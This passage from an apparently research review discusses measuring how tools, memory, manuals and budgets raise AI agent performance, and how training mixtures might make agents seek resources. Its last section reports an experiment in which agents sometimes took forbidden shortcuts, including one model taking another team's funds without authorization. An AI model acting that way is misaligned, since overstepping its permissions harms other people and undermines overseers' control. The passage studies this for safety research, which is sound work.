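Breadth can depend on the other resources even more than mean uplift does. *See and Remember* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested all eight combinations of three modules in an agent that answers questions by browsing websites. One module records the pages the agent has visited so that the agent can return to them. Adding this module alone raised the score by more than 6 points on five of the six types of question. When the agent already had the other two modules, which read images of pages and count items, adding it did not raise the score by that much on any type. With a threshold of 6 points and equal weights, the module's breadth is therefore 83% in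 the first case and zero in the second. Each type has only 80 to 140 questions, so the individual differences are noisy, but the module added less to the better-equipped agent's score on all six types.

Some pairs of resources hardly interact. In *SimSkill* (2026), an agent that works on traffic simulations solved 34 tasks without memory, 35 with semantic memory, 37 with procedural memory and 38 with both, so the separate gains of 1 and 3 add up exactly to the combined gain of 4. Median cost followed a different pattern. It was $0.78 with both kinds of memory but $1.31 or more with only one, apparently because the agent explored less when it had both.

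Resources can also interact by drawing on the same limited supply of tokens. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the total effect of giving an agent a tool, which includes the extra computation the tool brings, from its effect under a fixed budget. One study in this review found that a web agent's gains from added skills could disappear when the agent without them got more steps instead. Under a fixed budget, a long manual and a long set of notes may look like substitutes even if they share no information, because reading one leaves fewer tokens for the other. Experimenters should therefore state whether all combinations share one budget.

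### Sampling the combinations

With more than a handful of resources, researchers usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations. One method is to grant the resources one at a time in a random order, then repeat this with other random orders. Each order yields one measurement for every resource, so 100 orders of 20 resources require testing at most about 1,900 of the more than one million possible combinations.

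Even this can take many runs. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of each part of a skill, a set of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Testing 50 parts on 40 tasks, with ten orders and two ways of removing a part, would take 40,800 runs. The paper reduces this more than tenfold by using only eight tasks for each order, the same eight at every step, and by stopping once the score is close to that of the full skill. It also skips orders that would produce a broken skill, such as one with instructions to run a missing script.

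Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShapley*, tested whether Shapley values are worth the extra work, using the steps of skills for three tasks. Scoring each step by adding it alone or removing it from the full skill produced many ties, while the Shapley values differed between steps. Removing the steps with the highest Shapley values clearly lowered the success rate. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured success as an average over all the combinations without those steps, and Shapley values are also averages over combinations.

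The meaning of a Shapley value depends on the score it divides up. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) calculated values for eight tools given to GPT-4o-mini, such as a calculator and a stock-price lookup. Its method removes each tool in turn, then tests a random sample of other combinations. This takes about 130 runs per question, instead of the 256 needed to test every combination. Repeating the procedure gave similar values. The tool a question called for had an average value of 0.53, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant tools.

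AgentSHAP scores a combination of tools by how similar the agent's answer is to the one it gives with all its tools, not by whether the answer is right. A tool that turns a correct answer into a wrong one can therefore get a high value. No smaller set can score higher than the full set, so the method cannot show that an agent would do better without some of its tools. To measure uplift, one would keep the sampling procedure and replace similarity with task reward. For a long list of tools, the sampling would also need to change, because testing a fixed share of the combinations doubles the work with every tool added.

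In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured task success for all 16 combinations of weak and upgraded planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. A weak module ran on a weak model and an upgraded one ran on the model under test. No module was ever removed, so the study's values measure the benefit of upgrading a module rather than adding one.

### The 32-combination study

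*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, May 2026) is the fullest published test of agent components. It tests all 32 combinations of five components (tool use, memory, planning, structured reasoning and reflection) on two benchmarks. HotpotQA's questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and answers are scored from 0 to 1 by how many words they share with the correct one. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, scored by the fraction the agent gets right. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. Liu also ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama, two small Qwen models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, most of them on only some of the combinations.

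The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from each benchmark. The Shapley values are Liu's, and the other two columns come from the scores Liu reports for individual combinations.

| Component | HotpotQA: added alone | HotpotQA: lost when removed from the full set | HotpotQA: Shapley value | GSM8K: Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 | +0.194 |
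| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Tool use was by far the most valuable component on both benchmarks, and planning hurt performance on both. Memory raised the HotpotQA score when added to a bare agent but lowered it when added to an agent that had every other component. Its Shapley value was slightly negative on HotpotQA and slightly positive on GSM8K.

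Some agents with fewer components outperformed the agent with all five. On GSM8K, the agent with only tool use, structured reasoning and reflection got 43% of the problems right, while the agent with all five got 24%. On HotpotQA, the agent with only tool use averaged 0.233 over ten repetitions, while the agent with all five averaged 0.177.

This penalty for extra components was smaller in stronger models. On HotpotQA, the best combination tested beat the full set by 32% with the smaller Llama, 19% with the larger one and less than 1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the smaller Llama's score by 0.072 and raised the larger one's by the same amount. A plausible explanation is that unnecessary instructions distract a weak model, while a stronger model can ignore or even use them. The evidence for this trend is thin, partly because the 19% gap was not statistically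 significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored about 0.40 with every combination, below the larger Llama's best of 0.44, so something other than its ability, such as the four-step limit per question, may have kept its scores level.

Liu's components are also poor stand-ins for resources. Each one is a short block of text in the agent's prompt. The "memory" block is an instruction to keep track of what the agent has found out, and it adds no new information. Tool use comes closest to a real resource, but its block also contains the instructions for submitting an answer, as Liu acknowledges. The five GSM8K values add up to 0.24, the score of the full set, so the agent with no components must have scored about zero, probably because it failed to submit answers rather than because it got every problem wrong. Part of the large value of tool use therefore comes from enabling the agent to submit an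 answer at all.

Picking the best of 31 smaller sets by their scores on the same 100 questions favours sets that scored well by chance. In the run that covered all 32 combinations on HotpotQA, tool use alone scored 0.284, but it averaged only 0.233 over ten repetitions. Liu did not repeat the GSM8K comparison, so the gap between 43% and 24% is probably too large as well. A control with meaningless padding scored about 0.03, as low as agents without tools, so it can't show whether the length of the added text lowered scores.

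Two of Liu's main findings seem to conflict. A model that gives each component the same effect regardless of what else is present accounts for 91.6% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores, and Liu concludes that one can judge components independently. Yet Liu also reports that a component's effect often changes sign depending on context. For example, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tool use, but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were also present.

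The good fit comes mostly from one component, tool use. Agents with tool use averaged 0.204 and agents without it averaged 0.043, and this difference alone accounts for about 86% of the variation. Fixed effects for the other four components explain only about two fifths of the rest. A high overall fit is therefore weak evidence about whether those four interact.

Some of the reported interactions are probably noise. The score of a single combination typically varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between repetitions, which is about the size of many of the interactions. The interaction between structured reasoning and reflection, when added to tool use, was +0.126 in the original run but only +0.045 in the averages over ten repetitions. Most of the 20 largest violations of diminishing returns that Liu examined were changes of sign, and none of the 20 was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

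Liu also warns against building an agent one component at a time, claiming that every single addition to tool use lowers accuracy on GSM8K. But in the study's own scores, adding reflection to tool use raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%. Adding one component at a time would have found the best combination here, although it would fail with strict complements such as the network connection and the credential.

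### Reporting three numbers per resource

Reports should give the uplift from adding each resource alone, the loss from removing it from the full set, and its Shapley value. The first helps someone equipping a bare agent, and the second helps someone trying to cut an existing agent's costs or permissions. The Shapley value is a fair summary when nobody knows which other resources the agent will have.

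Measuring only the first two figures takes 2*k* + 2 conditions, or 12 instead of 32 for five resources. A large gap between them suggests complements or substitutes, which a four-condition test of the suspected pair can confirm. Close agreement is some evidence against interactions but doesn't rule them out, because with three or more resources, a resource's effect can still differ when only some of the others are present.

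To test the conjecture that training makes agents pursue broadly useful resources, experimenters need each resource's uplift in the combinations of resources that occur during training. If the available resources vary between episodes, experimenters should weight each combination by how often it occurs. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to every order in which the resources could be added.

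## Weighting tasks by their share of training

Mean uplift and breadth both depend on how much weight each task gets. Equal weighting is ambiguous, because it can mean equal weight for each benchmark or for each task. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, the larger token budgets raised scores by 5.1 points averaged over the five benchmarks, but by 3.8 points averaged over their 398 tasks. FrontierMath, with 12 tasks, has 20% of the weight in the first average and 3% in the second. Neither percentage is based on how much mathematics an agent practises in training.

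Evaluators assemble benchmarks for other purposes, such as comparing models, and often build them around the tools they supply. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 67 diagnostic tools for agents that develop machine-learning models, such as a check for missing data. They looked for information that an agent had lacked in a failed run, wrote a tool to supply it, reran the same task, and kept the tool if the agent no longer failed. This procedure fits the tools closely to the tasks, but it may also keep some useless tools, since an agent that fails once can pass on the next run by luck.

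After training with these tools, the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 69.2% of test tasks with them and 51.2% without them, a difference of 18 points. Those test tasks reused the templates of the training tasks, and the difference was 7 points on tasks with new data sources or new things to predict, with only 100 runs per condition. The 18-point figure is a fair estimate for a training run made up mostly of similar tasks, but not for a broader one.

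Developers sometimes choose training tasks in the same way, though. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes adding older examples to the search training only where the search tool measurably helped. For one stage of the training described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA kept only image questions that were nearly impossible to answer without tools such as cropping and zooming. In this kind of training, a tool is broadly useful even if it would seldom help elsewhere.

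### Tasks, episodes and tokens

The number of tasks of each kind is the easiest weight to find, because technical reports often publish it. But a training run may use some tasks many times and others not at all. Each kind's share of episodes accounts for this, and is the natural weight for measuring how much a resource raises average reward during training.

Episodes also differ in length. Suppose a batch contains 90 mathematics episodes of 5,000 tokens each and 10 software episodes of 100,000 tokens each. Software then makes up 10% of the episodes but 69% of the tokens. (Only tokens that the model wrote should count, because training does not adjust the model to produce the text that tools return.)

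Which share matters depends on how the training algorithm averages. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, weights every token in the batch equally, so software would dominate this batch. The formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* weights every attempt equally, whatever its length, so software would count for 10%. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a Xiaomi model, weights every task equally, so software would also count for 10% if each task got the same number of attempts.

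### Tasks that carry no learning signal

All three models learn by a group-relative method, in which the agent makes a group of several attempts at each task. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes the agent's actions in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If eight attempts at a task all fail, the average reward and every advantage are 0, so the agent learns nothing from the task. If two succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If the agent opened the manual only in the two successful attempts, opening it is one of the actions that training strengthens.

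A resource can therefore decide whether a task teaches the agent anything. If the agent passes with probability *p* and makes *G* independent attempts, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is:

P(signal) = 1 − *p*ᴳ − (1 − *p*)ᴳ

With 16 attempts per group, a manual that raises the pass rate from 1% to 10% increases the share of groups with a signal from 15% to 81%. The uplift is slightly larger if a manual raises the pass rate from 90% to 100%, but the share of groups with a signal then falls from 81% to zero.

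The signal also varies in size. With pass-or-fail rewards, the average size of an advantage in a group is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the share of attempts in the group that passed. This is 0.5 when half the attempts pass and about 0.12 when one in 16 does. Some versions of the method also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This roughly doubles the weight of a task the agent passes once in 16 attempts, relative to one it passes half the time. Yu and colleagues leave this step out because it makes a task's weight depend on its difficulty.

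Developers often remove tasks that provide no training signal. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes using two filters to reduce 10,000 tool-use tasks to about 2,000. One filter removed tasks that the model solved reliably or never solved. Some developers filter during training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes generating about 1.5 times as many groups as needed and discarding those in which every attempt earned the same reward.

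Filtering out groups of attempts that all pass or all fail changes each kind of task's share of training. Suppose a run samples coding and search tasks equally often, but 80% of the coding groups and only 20% of the search groups contain both passes and failures. After filtering, coding makes up 80% of what the agent learns from. The training software in *MiMo-V2.6* also filters out these groups, but a component called a sample mixer keeps each kind of task's share stable.

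For the conjecture about intrinsic pursuit, the best weight for a task is its share of the updates that carry a signal. The share is counted in tokens, attempts or tasks, depending on how the algorithm averages. Tasks that the agent always fails still count when measuring how much the resource raises reward. But they don't train the agent to be selective, because attempts that waste steps on a useless manual score no worse than the others.

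The pass rates used to compute these weights should come from the condition in which the agent trains. If the agent trains with a manual but the pass rates come from the withhold condition, every task the agent can solve only with the manual gets a weight of zero, and the estimate of breadth leaves out the tasks on which the manual matters most.

### Published mixtures

Two technical reports on open-weight models, *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), give counts of the tasks used to train agents. The second report is on an earlier model from Xiaomi. The table shows the counts and the percentages calculated from them.

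| Kind of agent task | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 (59.0%) | 150,000 (46.9%) |
| Writing and repairing code | 24,667 (28.9%) | 120,000 (37.5%) |
| General tool use | 4,417 (5.2%) | 50,000 (15.6%) |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 (6.9%) | not listed |

Search is the largest category in both, so information from the web should be useful across a large part of this training. But neither column is a complete mixture. DeepSeek combined the agent tasks in a single stage with reasoning tasks and training on human preferences, which the table of agent tasks leaves out. Xiaomi's 320,000 agent tasks never formed a single mixture, because Xiaomi first trained separate teacher models for search, coding and other domains, then trained one model to imitate them.

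*Mellum2 Technical Report* gives the breakdown of an entire reinforcement-learning mixture of about 260,000 tasks. For the version of the model that answers without first writing out its reasoning, the shares are 23% mathematics, 22% code, 19% following instructions, 14% tool use, 13% reasoning puzzles and 9% knowledge questions. The version that writes out its reasoning was trained on a larger share of mathematics (28%) and a smaller share of knowledge questions (4%).

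These categories don't correspond to resources. Some of the mathematics problems come with a calculator and others with a tool for running Python, so the 14% labelled as tool use understates how often the agent has tools. To estimate how broadly permission to run code helps, an experimenter would need to know how many tasks allow the agent to run code, whatever their subject.

Some mixtures are designed to favor tasks that use particular resources. *ParaAgent* (2026) used 16,384 reinforcement learning tasks chosen to require many tool calls. *CUA-Master* (2026) has a more even mixture of training data for agents that operate a computer, with eight domains whose shares range from 9.4% (science and research) to 18.4% (business and administration). About nine tenths of those samples are for supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate examples, and only 12,000 are for reinforcement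 learning.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published comparable counts for their leading models. An outside researcher would need the share of each kind of task, the number of attempts, the averaging rule and the resources the agent had in each episode. Mixtures from open-weight models are a reasonable starting point for guesses, but they vary too much for any one to represent an undisclosed mixture.

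### One set of gains, two mixtures

To show how much the weights can matter, the table applies two invented sets of weights to the five gains from extra compute that McFadyen and colleagues measured. The first set represents training mostly on software work, and the second represents training mostly on mathematics and expert questions.

| Benchmark | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold budget | Software-heavy weights | Question-heavy weights |
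|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 1.26 | 9.2 | 40% | 10% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.27 | 1.0 | 40% | 10% |
| FrontierMath | 11.67 | 11.7 | 10% | 40% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.87 | 6.3 | 5% | 35% |
| HealthBench | 0.32 | 0.1 | 5% | 5% |

With the software-heavy weights, the mean uplift is:

0.40 × 1.26 + 0.40 × 0.27 + 0.10 × 11.67 + 0.05 × 11.87 + 0.05 × 0.32 ≈ 2.4 points

With the question-heavy weights, the weighted average gain is about 9.0 points, nearly four times as much, although the gain on each task is unchanged. Breadth, the share of training on which the larger budget adds more than 5 points, changes even more, from 15% in the first mixture to 75% in the second.

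The mixtures give more similar results after adjusting for the unequal budget increases. The mean gain per tenfold increase in budget is about 5.6 points with the software-heavy weights and 7.9 with the question-heavy ones. TerminalBench accounts for most of this change.

TerminalBench also makes the adjusted comparison fragile, because it contributes two thirds of the 5.6 points. If its gain per tenfold budget were 7 points higher, which is within its spread across models, the difference between the two mixtures would almost disappear. Experimenters should therefore measure uplift most precisely on the tasks with the largest weights.

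Changing the mixture can also change how the agent behaves. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that works with images, to use visual tools. Changing the starting mixture for reinforcement learning moved the agent's accuracy by up to 6.0 points and its rate of tool use by up to 52.9 points. With too many tasks labelled "repairable", apparently those where the tool's output can correct a wrong answer, the agent called tools 98.1% of the time, and the net gain from the tools fell to −4.3 points, the lowest of any mixture tested.

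This fits the argument that an agent becomes less selective when a resource helps in most of its training. However, the agent already had the tools, so this is evidence about uptake rather than acquisition. Halving or doubling the share of one category changed accuracy by no more than 2.0 points, so moderate errors in the weights may have little effect on accuracy.

The variety of tasks in training can matter as well as their proportions. In *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026), a small model that trained on a single set of questions quickly settled on one search method. When it trained on a mixture of question sets, it could discover other methods that worked on some questions and apply them to the rest.

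### When the mixture is unknown

An experimenter who doesn't know the mixture can still report a range. Suppose there are two types of task. Resource A has an uplift of 12 points on the first type and 1 point on the second, while resource B has an uplift of 5 points on both. If the first type makes up a share *w* of training, the mean uplifts are:

Resource A: 12*w* + 1 × (1 − *w*) = 1 + 11*w*

Resource B: 5

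The mean uplift of resource A could be anywhere from 1 to 12 points. A and B have the same mean uplift when *w* is 4/11, and A's is higher when web tasks make up more than about 36% of training. This threshold is often more useful than the range, because a developer who would not publish a full training mixture might still confirm that web tasks make up more than 36% of it.

For any two resources, the crossing point is:

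*w*\* = (*b*₂ − *a*₂) / [(*a*₁ − *a*₂) − (*b*₁ − *b*₂)]

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the uplifts of A on the two types of task, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are those of B. If *w*\* is not between 0 and 1, the same resource helps more in every mixture, so the experimenter can rank the two without knowing the weights.

Noise in the uplifts makes the crossing point uncertain. If the true value of the 12-point uplift could be anywhere from 9 to 15, the crossing point could be anywhere from 50% down to 29%. The crossing point also applies only to mean uplift. If breadth is measured with a 2-point threshold instead, B's breadth is 100% and A's is *w*, so A can never be broader than B.

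The published counts can show whether a reversal is realistic. Suppose that A is web search, which adds 12 points on search tasks and 1 point on all others, and that B is a larger token budget, which adds 5 points on every task. The mean uplift of web search would be 7.5 points on the agent tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2* and 6.2 points on those in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, higher than that of the larger budget in both cases. The mixture in *Mellum2 Technical Report* has no category for web search, so the mean uplift of web search there would be about 1 point, and the larger budget would help more.

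Even the DeepSeek result depends on tasks that the table of agent tasks leaves out. If the same stage also included more than about 53,000 reasoning and preference tasks, and used each task equally often, the 50,275 search tasks would make up less than 36% of the total and the larger token budget would come out ahead.

With more than two types of task, the experimenter can set a plausible minimum and maximum for each weight. Mean uplift is a weighted sum, so it is highest when the tasks with the largest uplifts get as much weight as the limits allow, and lowest when the tasks with the smallest uplifts do. The same method gives a range for breadth. To compare two resources, the experimenter should apply the method to the difference between their uplifts on each task, because their separate ranges can overlap even if one resource has the higher mean uplift under every plausible set of weights.

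### Mixtures that change during training

Developers train many models in stages, with a different mixture of tasks in each. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on all types of environment together, then on software engineering alone, and then on human preferences. NVIDIA trained on software engineering separately because those episodes take much longer and would have slowed everything else down. Write access to files could have moderate breadth in the first stage, very high breadth in the second and very low in the third.

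How much a resource helps can change during training even when each domain's share of tasks stays fixed. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), each batch has a fixed share of tasks from every domain, but the tasks become harder as training goes on. A manual might add little early on, when the agent passes most tasks without it, and much more later.

To summarize a run with several stages, one can estimate the uplifts at a checkpoint in each stage and average them:

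*U* = Σₛ *v*ₛ Σᵢ *w*ᵢₛ*u*ᵢₛ

Here *v*ₛ is stage *s*'s share of training, *w*ᵢₛ is the weight of task *i* within that stage, and *u*ᵢₛ is the uplift on task *i* at that stage.

Yu and colleagues' results show why testing only a checkpoint from the end of training is not enough. Their diagnostic tools raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by 1.2 points before any training, by 4.8 points after learning from demonstrations, and by 18 points after reinforcement learning. With 250 runs per condition, the first two differences could be noise. If the uplift rose steadily during reinforcement learning, it averaged about 11 points over that stage, much less than the 18 points at the end.

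A task's share of training also depends on how many prompts each stage uses. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, training of the larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, ends with two stages in which it learns to imitate several specialist teachers. The teacher for agent tasks guided the model on 35% of the prompts in the first stage and none in the second. The first stage had 30 steps of 512 prompts and the second had 40 steps of 1,024, so the agent teacher's share across both stages was 9.5%. Averaging the two percentages without weighting them would give 17.5%.

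In these stages, the model learns wherever it chooses different words than the teacher would have, so it can learn from a task even if every attempt fails. It can therefore pick up a habit whether or not that habit earns reward on the tasks in the current mixture. The teacher for image tools, for example, practised on questions that were nearly impossible without them. Judging how broadly those tools helped would require looking at the teacher's mixture as well as the student's.

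An average over the whole run also weights early and late training equally, which may be wrong if later stages undo what the agent learned earlier. NVIDIA found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps during the imitation stages and then declined. The mean uplift and breadth for each stage are therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

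## Separating acquisition from use

The uplifts in these averages don't show whether an agent would obtain a resource if it had to. To earn extra reward from a resource, an agent has to obtain it, still have it when it matters, use it, and do better as a result. The grant condition skips the first step. Its uplift therefore combines how often the agent uses the resource with how much that helps, and leaves out what the agent would give up to get it.

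### The effect of using a resource

Suppose a manual raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 46%, and the agent opens it in 30% of episodes. In 100 episodes, that is six extra successes and 30 uses of the manual. If a manual that stays closed changes nothing, all six extra successes come from those 30 episodes:

effect among users = uplift ÷ uptake = 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20 points

An agent that always opened the manual wouldn't necessarily gain 20 points on average, because an agent that chooses when to open it may leave it closed mostly on tasks where it wouldn't help.

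The grant condition alone isn't enough to measure this effect, and neither are logs of ordinary use, because the agent chooses when to open the manual. If it opens the manual mainly on hard tasks, it might succeed in 32% of those episodes and in 52% of the others. The manual would then appear to lower the success rate by 20 percentage points, even if it had raised the rate from 12% to 32% in the episodes where the agent used it.

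The calculation must be corrected if the agent sometimes finds the manual in the withhold condition. If it does so in 10% of episodes, the grant raises uptake by only 20 percentage points, and the effect is 6 ÷ 0.20, or 30 points. This assumes that the agent would also have used a supplied manual in every episode where it found one itself.

The assumption that unused grants change nothing can fail in either direction. Let *q* be the uptake, *e* the effect in episodes where the agent uses the resource, and *d* the effect in the others. The uplift is then:

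*u* = *qe* + (1 − *q*)*d*

Notes in the prompt make it longer whether or not the agent uses them. If unused notes lower the score by 4 points, the effect among users is (6 + 0.7 × 4) ÷ 0.30, or about 29 points. An unused resource can also help. For example, an agent with permission to restore deleted files might try a bolder repair and never need to restore anything. If having the permission adds 2 points in episodes where the agent doesn't use it, the effect among users is about 15 points.

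The assumption is safest for a token budget that the agent doesn't know about. The agent uses the larger budget only when it runs past the smaller cap, and until then the two conditions are the same. The assumption is hardest to defend for text that the software places in the prompt, because you can't tell from any log whether the model used it, so it is better to report only the uplift for that kind of resource.

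Low uptake also magnifies noise. With 100 tasks and five runs per condition, the margin of error on the uplift is ±6 points. Dividing by an uptake of 30% widens it to ±20 points for the effect among users, so an estimated effect of 20 points would barely differ from zero. At an uptake of 5%, each point of error in the uplift becomes 20 points of error in the effect among users.

### What it is worth to go and get it

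Now suppose that the agent starts without the manual and can search for it. The search succeeds 80% of the time and lowers reward by 3 points, through lost steps, whether or not it succeeds. In the episodes where the agent would use the manual, trying to get it is worth:

0.80 × 20 − 3 = 13 points

In the remaining episodes, searching lowers the score by 3 points with no benefit. An agent that always searches therefore gains an average of 0.30 × 13 − 0.70 × 3 = 1.8 points per episode. An agent that searches only when it would use the manual gains an average of 0.30 × 13 = 3.9 points, which is 2.1 points more.

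Despite the 6-point uplift from having the manual, always searching for it would lower average reward if the search succeeded less than half the time. Searching only when the manual is needed would still raise average reward as long as the search succeeded more than 15% of the time. An agent that can't tell when it will need the manual may therefore do best never to look for it.

The 13-point figure is based on the assumptions that a manual the agent finds helps as much as one it is given, and that a failed search loses no more points than a successful one. A failed search may lose more, because an agent that can't find the manual may keep looking. If a failed search lost 15 points, searching would gain 10.6 points instead of 13. Searching can also help in other ways, as when an agent looking for the manual comes across a working example.

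Experimenters can avoid most of these assumptions by letting the agent obtain the resource and directly measuring the reward it earns. The calculation is still useful for deciding which tasks to test and for explaining why an agent doesn't seek something that would help it. The search might take too much effort, or the agent might not use what it found.

The only downside this calculation counts is lost reward, which is the right measure for predicting what training strengthens. It leaves out the user's time and the risk of giving an agent more access, so someone deciding whether to let agents request permissions has to consider those separately.

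### Training with the resource always supplied

Many developers put the tools and documents for a task in place before the episode begins. Because the agent doesn't fetch them during the episode, training can't strengthen fetching, but it can still strengthen the agent's use of them.

Suppose the manual is always in the project folder, the agent opens it at random in 30% of attempts, and opening it raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. Attempts that use the manual then succeed at a rate 14 percentage points above the 46% average, so training makes the agent open it more often. If the agent searches for another copy, it wastes steps, so training makes it search less often.

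*When Lower Privileges Suffice*, for example, uses reinforcement learning to discourage excess privilege. Every episode supplies all the tools, so the training can directly reward choosing one tool over another, but it can't directly reward requesting a missing tool.

Training of this kind could still affect acquisition indirectly. An agent that has learned to search for files on other tasks might search for a missing manual too. Learning to use manuals well also makes them more useful to the agent, so if a later stage of training didn't provide them, obtaining them would earn a larger reward.

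Training can reward acquisition directly only if some episodes start without the resource, the agent can obtain it, and the agent sometimes tries to. If the agent tries in 1% of episodes, only about 15% of groups of 16 episodes will include one where it tries. Acquisition could therefore remain rare for a long time even if it increases reward.

This changes which breadth matters for the conjecture about intrinsic pursuit. Suppose documentation helps in 90% of training episodes, but the developers supply it in most of those, so the agent has to find it in only 10% of episodes overall. If each search lowers the score by 3 points, an agent that always searches loses 2.7 points per episode on average compared with one that searches only when it needs to. That loss would be only 0.3 points if the agent had to find the documentation in all 90%. A resource can therefore be broadly useful throughout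 training even when the agent scores better by seeking it selectively. Experimenters should record how each episode provides the resource as well as whether it helps.

### Four conditions

To separate acquisition from use, experimenters need four versions of a task.

| Condition | The agent's situation | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | It lacks the resource and cannot get it | Reward, and any attempts to get it |
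| Supplied | It has the resource from the start | Reward and uptake |
| Obtainable and useful | It can get the resource at a cost, and the resource helps | Attempts, successes, uptake and reward |
| Obtainable and useless | It can get the resource at the same cost, but the resource cannot help | Attempts and reward |

The uplift is the agent's reward when the resource is supplied minus its reward when the resource is absent. To measure how much the agent gains from being able to obtain a useful resource itself, subtract its reward when the resource is absent from its reward when the resource is obtainable. This gain is what remains after subtracting any reward lost in trying to obtain the resource. If the uplift is large but this gain is small, the counts of attempts, successes and uses show where the agent loses the benefit.

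Of these measures, the rate at which the agent seeks a useless resource comes closest to measuring intrinsic pursuit. Suppose an agent seeks the manual in 70% of episodes where it would help and in 15% where it wouldn't. Most of its seeking then depends on usefulness. The 15% rate could reflect intrinsic pursuit, but the agent might also have misread the task or expected the manual to help.

To reduce that ambiguity, the agent needs enough information to tell that the resource is useless. The environment can offer the manual for a library that the task clearly does not use, or it can give the agent the only relevant page before offering the full manual. The offer should have the same wording, position and cost as in the useful version. The environment should also reset after each episode, and the agent should know this, so that it has no reason to save the resource for later.

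A low rate of seeking a useless resource means little if the agent also rarely seeks the useful one, because it may not have noticed that it could get either. The number of runs also matters, because an agent that never seeks the useless resource in 100 independent episodes could have a true rate as high as about 3%.

### Shortcuts in seven workplace tasks

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the closest published experiment to this design. It tested ten models on seven simulated office and computing tasks, such as submitting a computing job before a deadline. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that usually makes the task easier to finish, for example by taking resources without authorization. The agent has to discover both from the files and tools in its workspace.

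Each task has eight variants, which differ in, for example, whether the rules allow the shortcut and whether it helps. Each model attempted every variant of every task three times, for 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the environment to determine whether the agent had taken the shortcut. Two runs were added to the count after manual review.

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for the baseline and for the variant where the official route was blocked. The other counts in the table are calculated from the differences they report, and all eight counts add up to 86.

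| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: forbidden but useful | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Vague rules | 14 | 6.7% |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, with the official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

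Agents took the shortcut in 17 of the 840 runs (2.0%) where the rules clearly forbade it and the official route was open. The overall figure of 5.1% includes 18 runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so it is not a rate of rule-breaking.

Blocking the official route raised the rate at which agents took the shortcut by 15.7 points. Agents completed 98.9% of tasks when the official route was open, so the shortcut could add very little to completion until that route was blocked and no agent could finish by the official procedure. Telling agents that success was critical did not produce a similar increase, which suggests that they responded more to how much the shortcut could help with the task than to the urgency of the request.

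When a route was blocked, agents took the shortcut in only 17.6% of runs. Taking it did not guarantee success, since only 12.0% of the runs with a blocked route ended in completion. In one pair of runs on the same blocked task, GLM-5.1 took another team's funds and finished, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete.

The best evidence on intrinsic pursuit comes from the two variants that permitted the shortcut. Agents took it in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and in one of 210 when it was useless. In the budget task, an agent can learn from the written policy when a transfer is irrelevant to success, and so when it can leave the money alone. If the runs were independent, the one case would put the true rate of taking a useless shortcut below about 2.6%. That limit should be somewhat higher because each model attempted each task three times, so the runs aren't fully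 independent.

This result is evidence against a strong tendency to collect useless resources, at least in these models and tasks. The evidence would be stronger if agents had often taken the useful shortcut. They had little reason to take it because the official route nearly always worked, so even a habit of taking whatever helps had little chance to appear.

The experiment also doesn't separate obtaining a resource from using it. In the budget task, for example, the program records a shortcut only when the transfer succeeds, so its records leave out failed attempts and don't show what the agent did with the money. No condition supplies the resource from the start, so the experiment can't measure its uplift or uptake.

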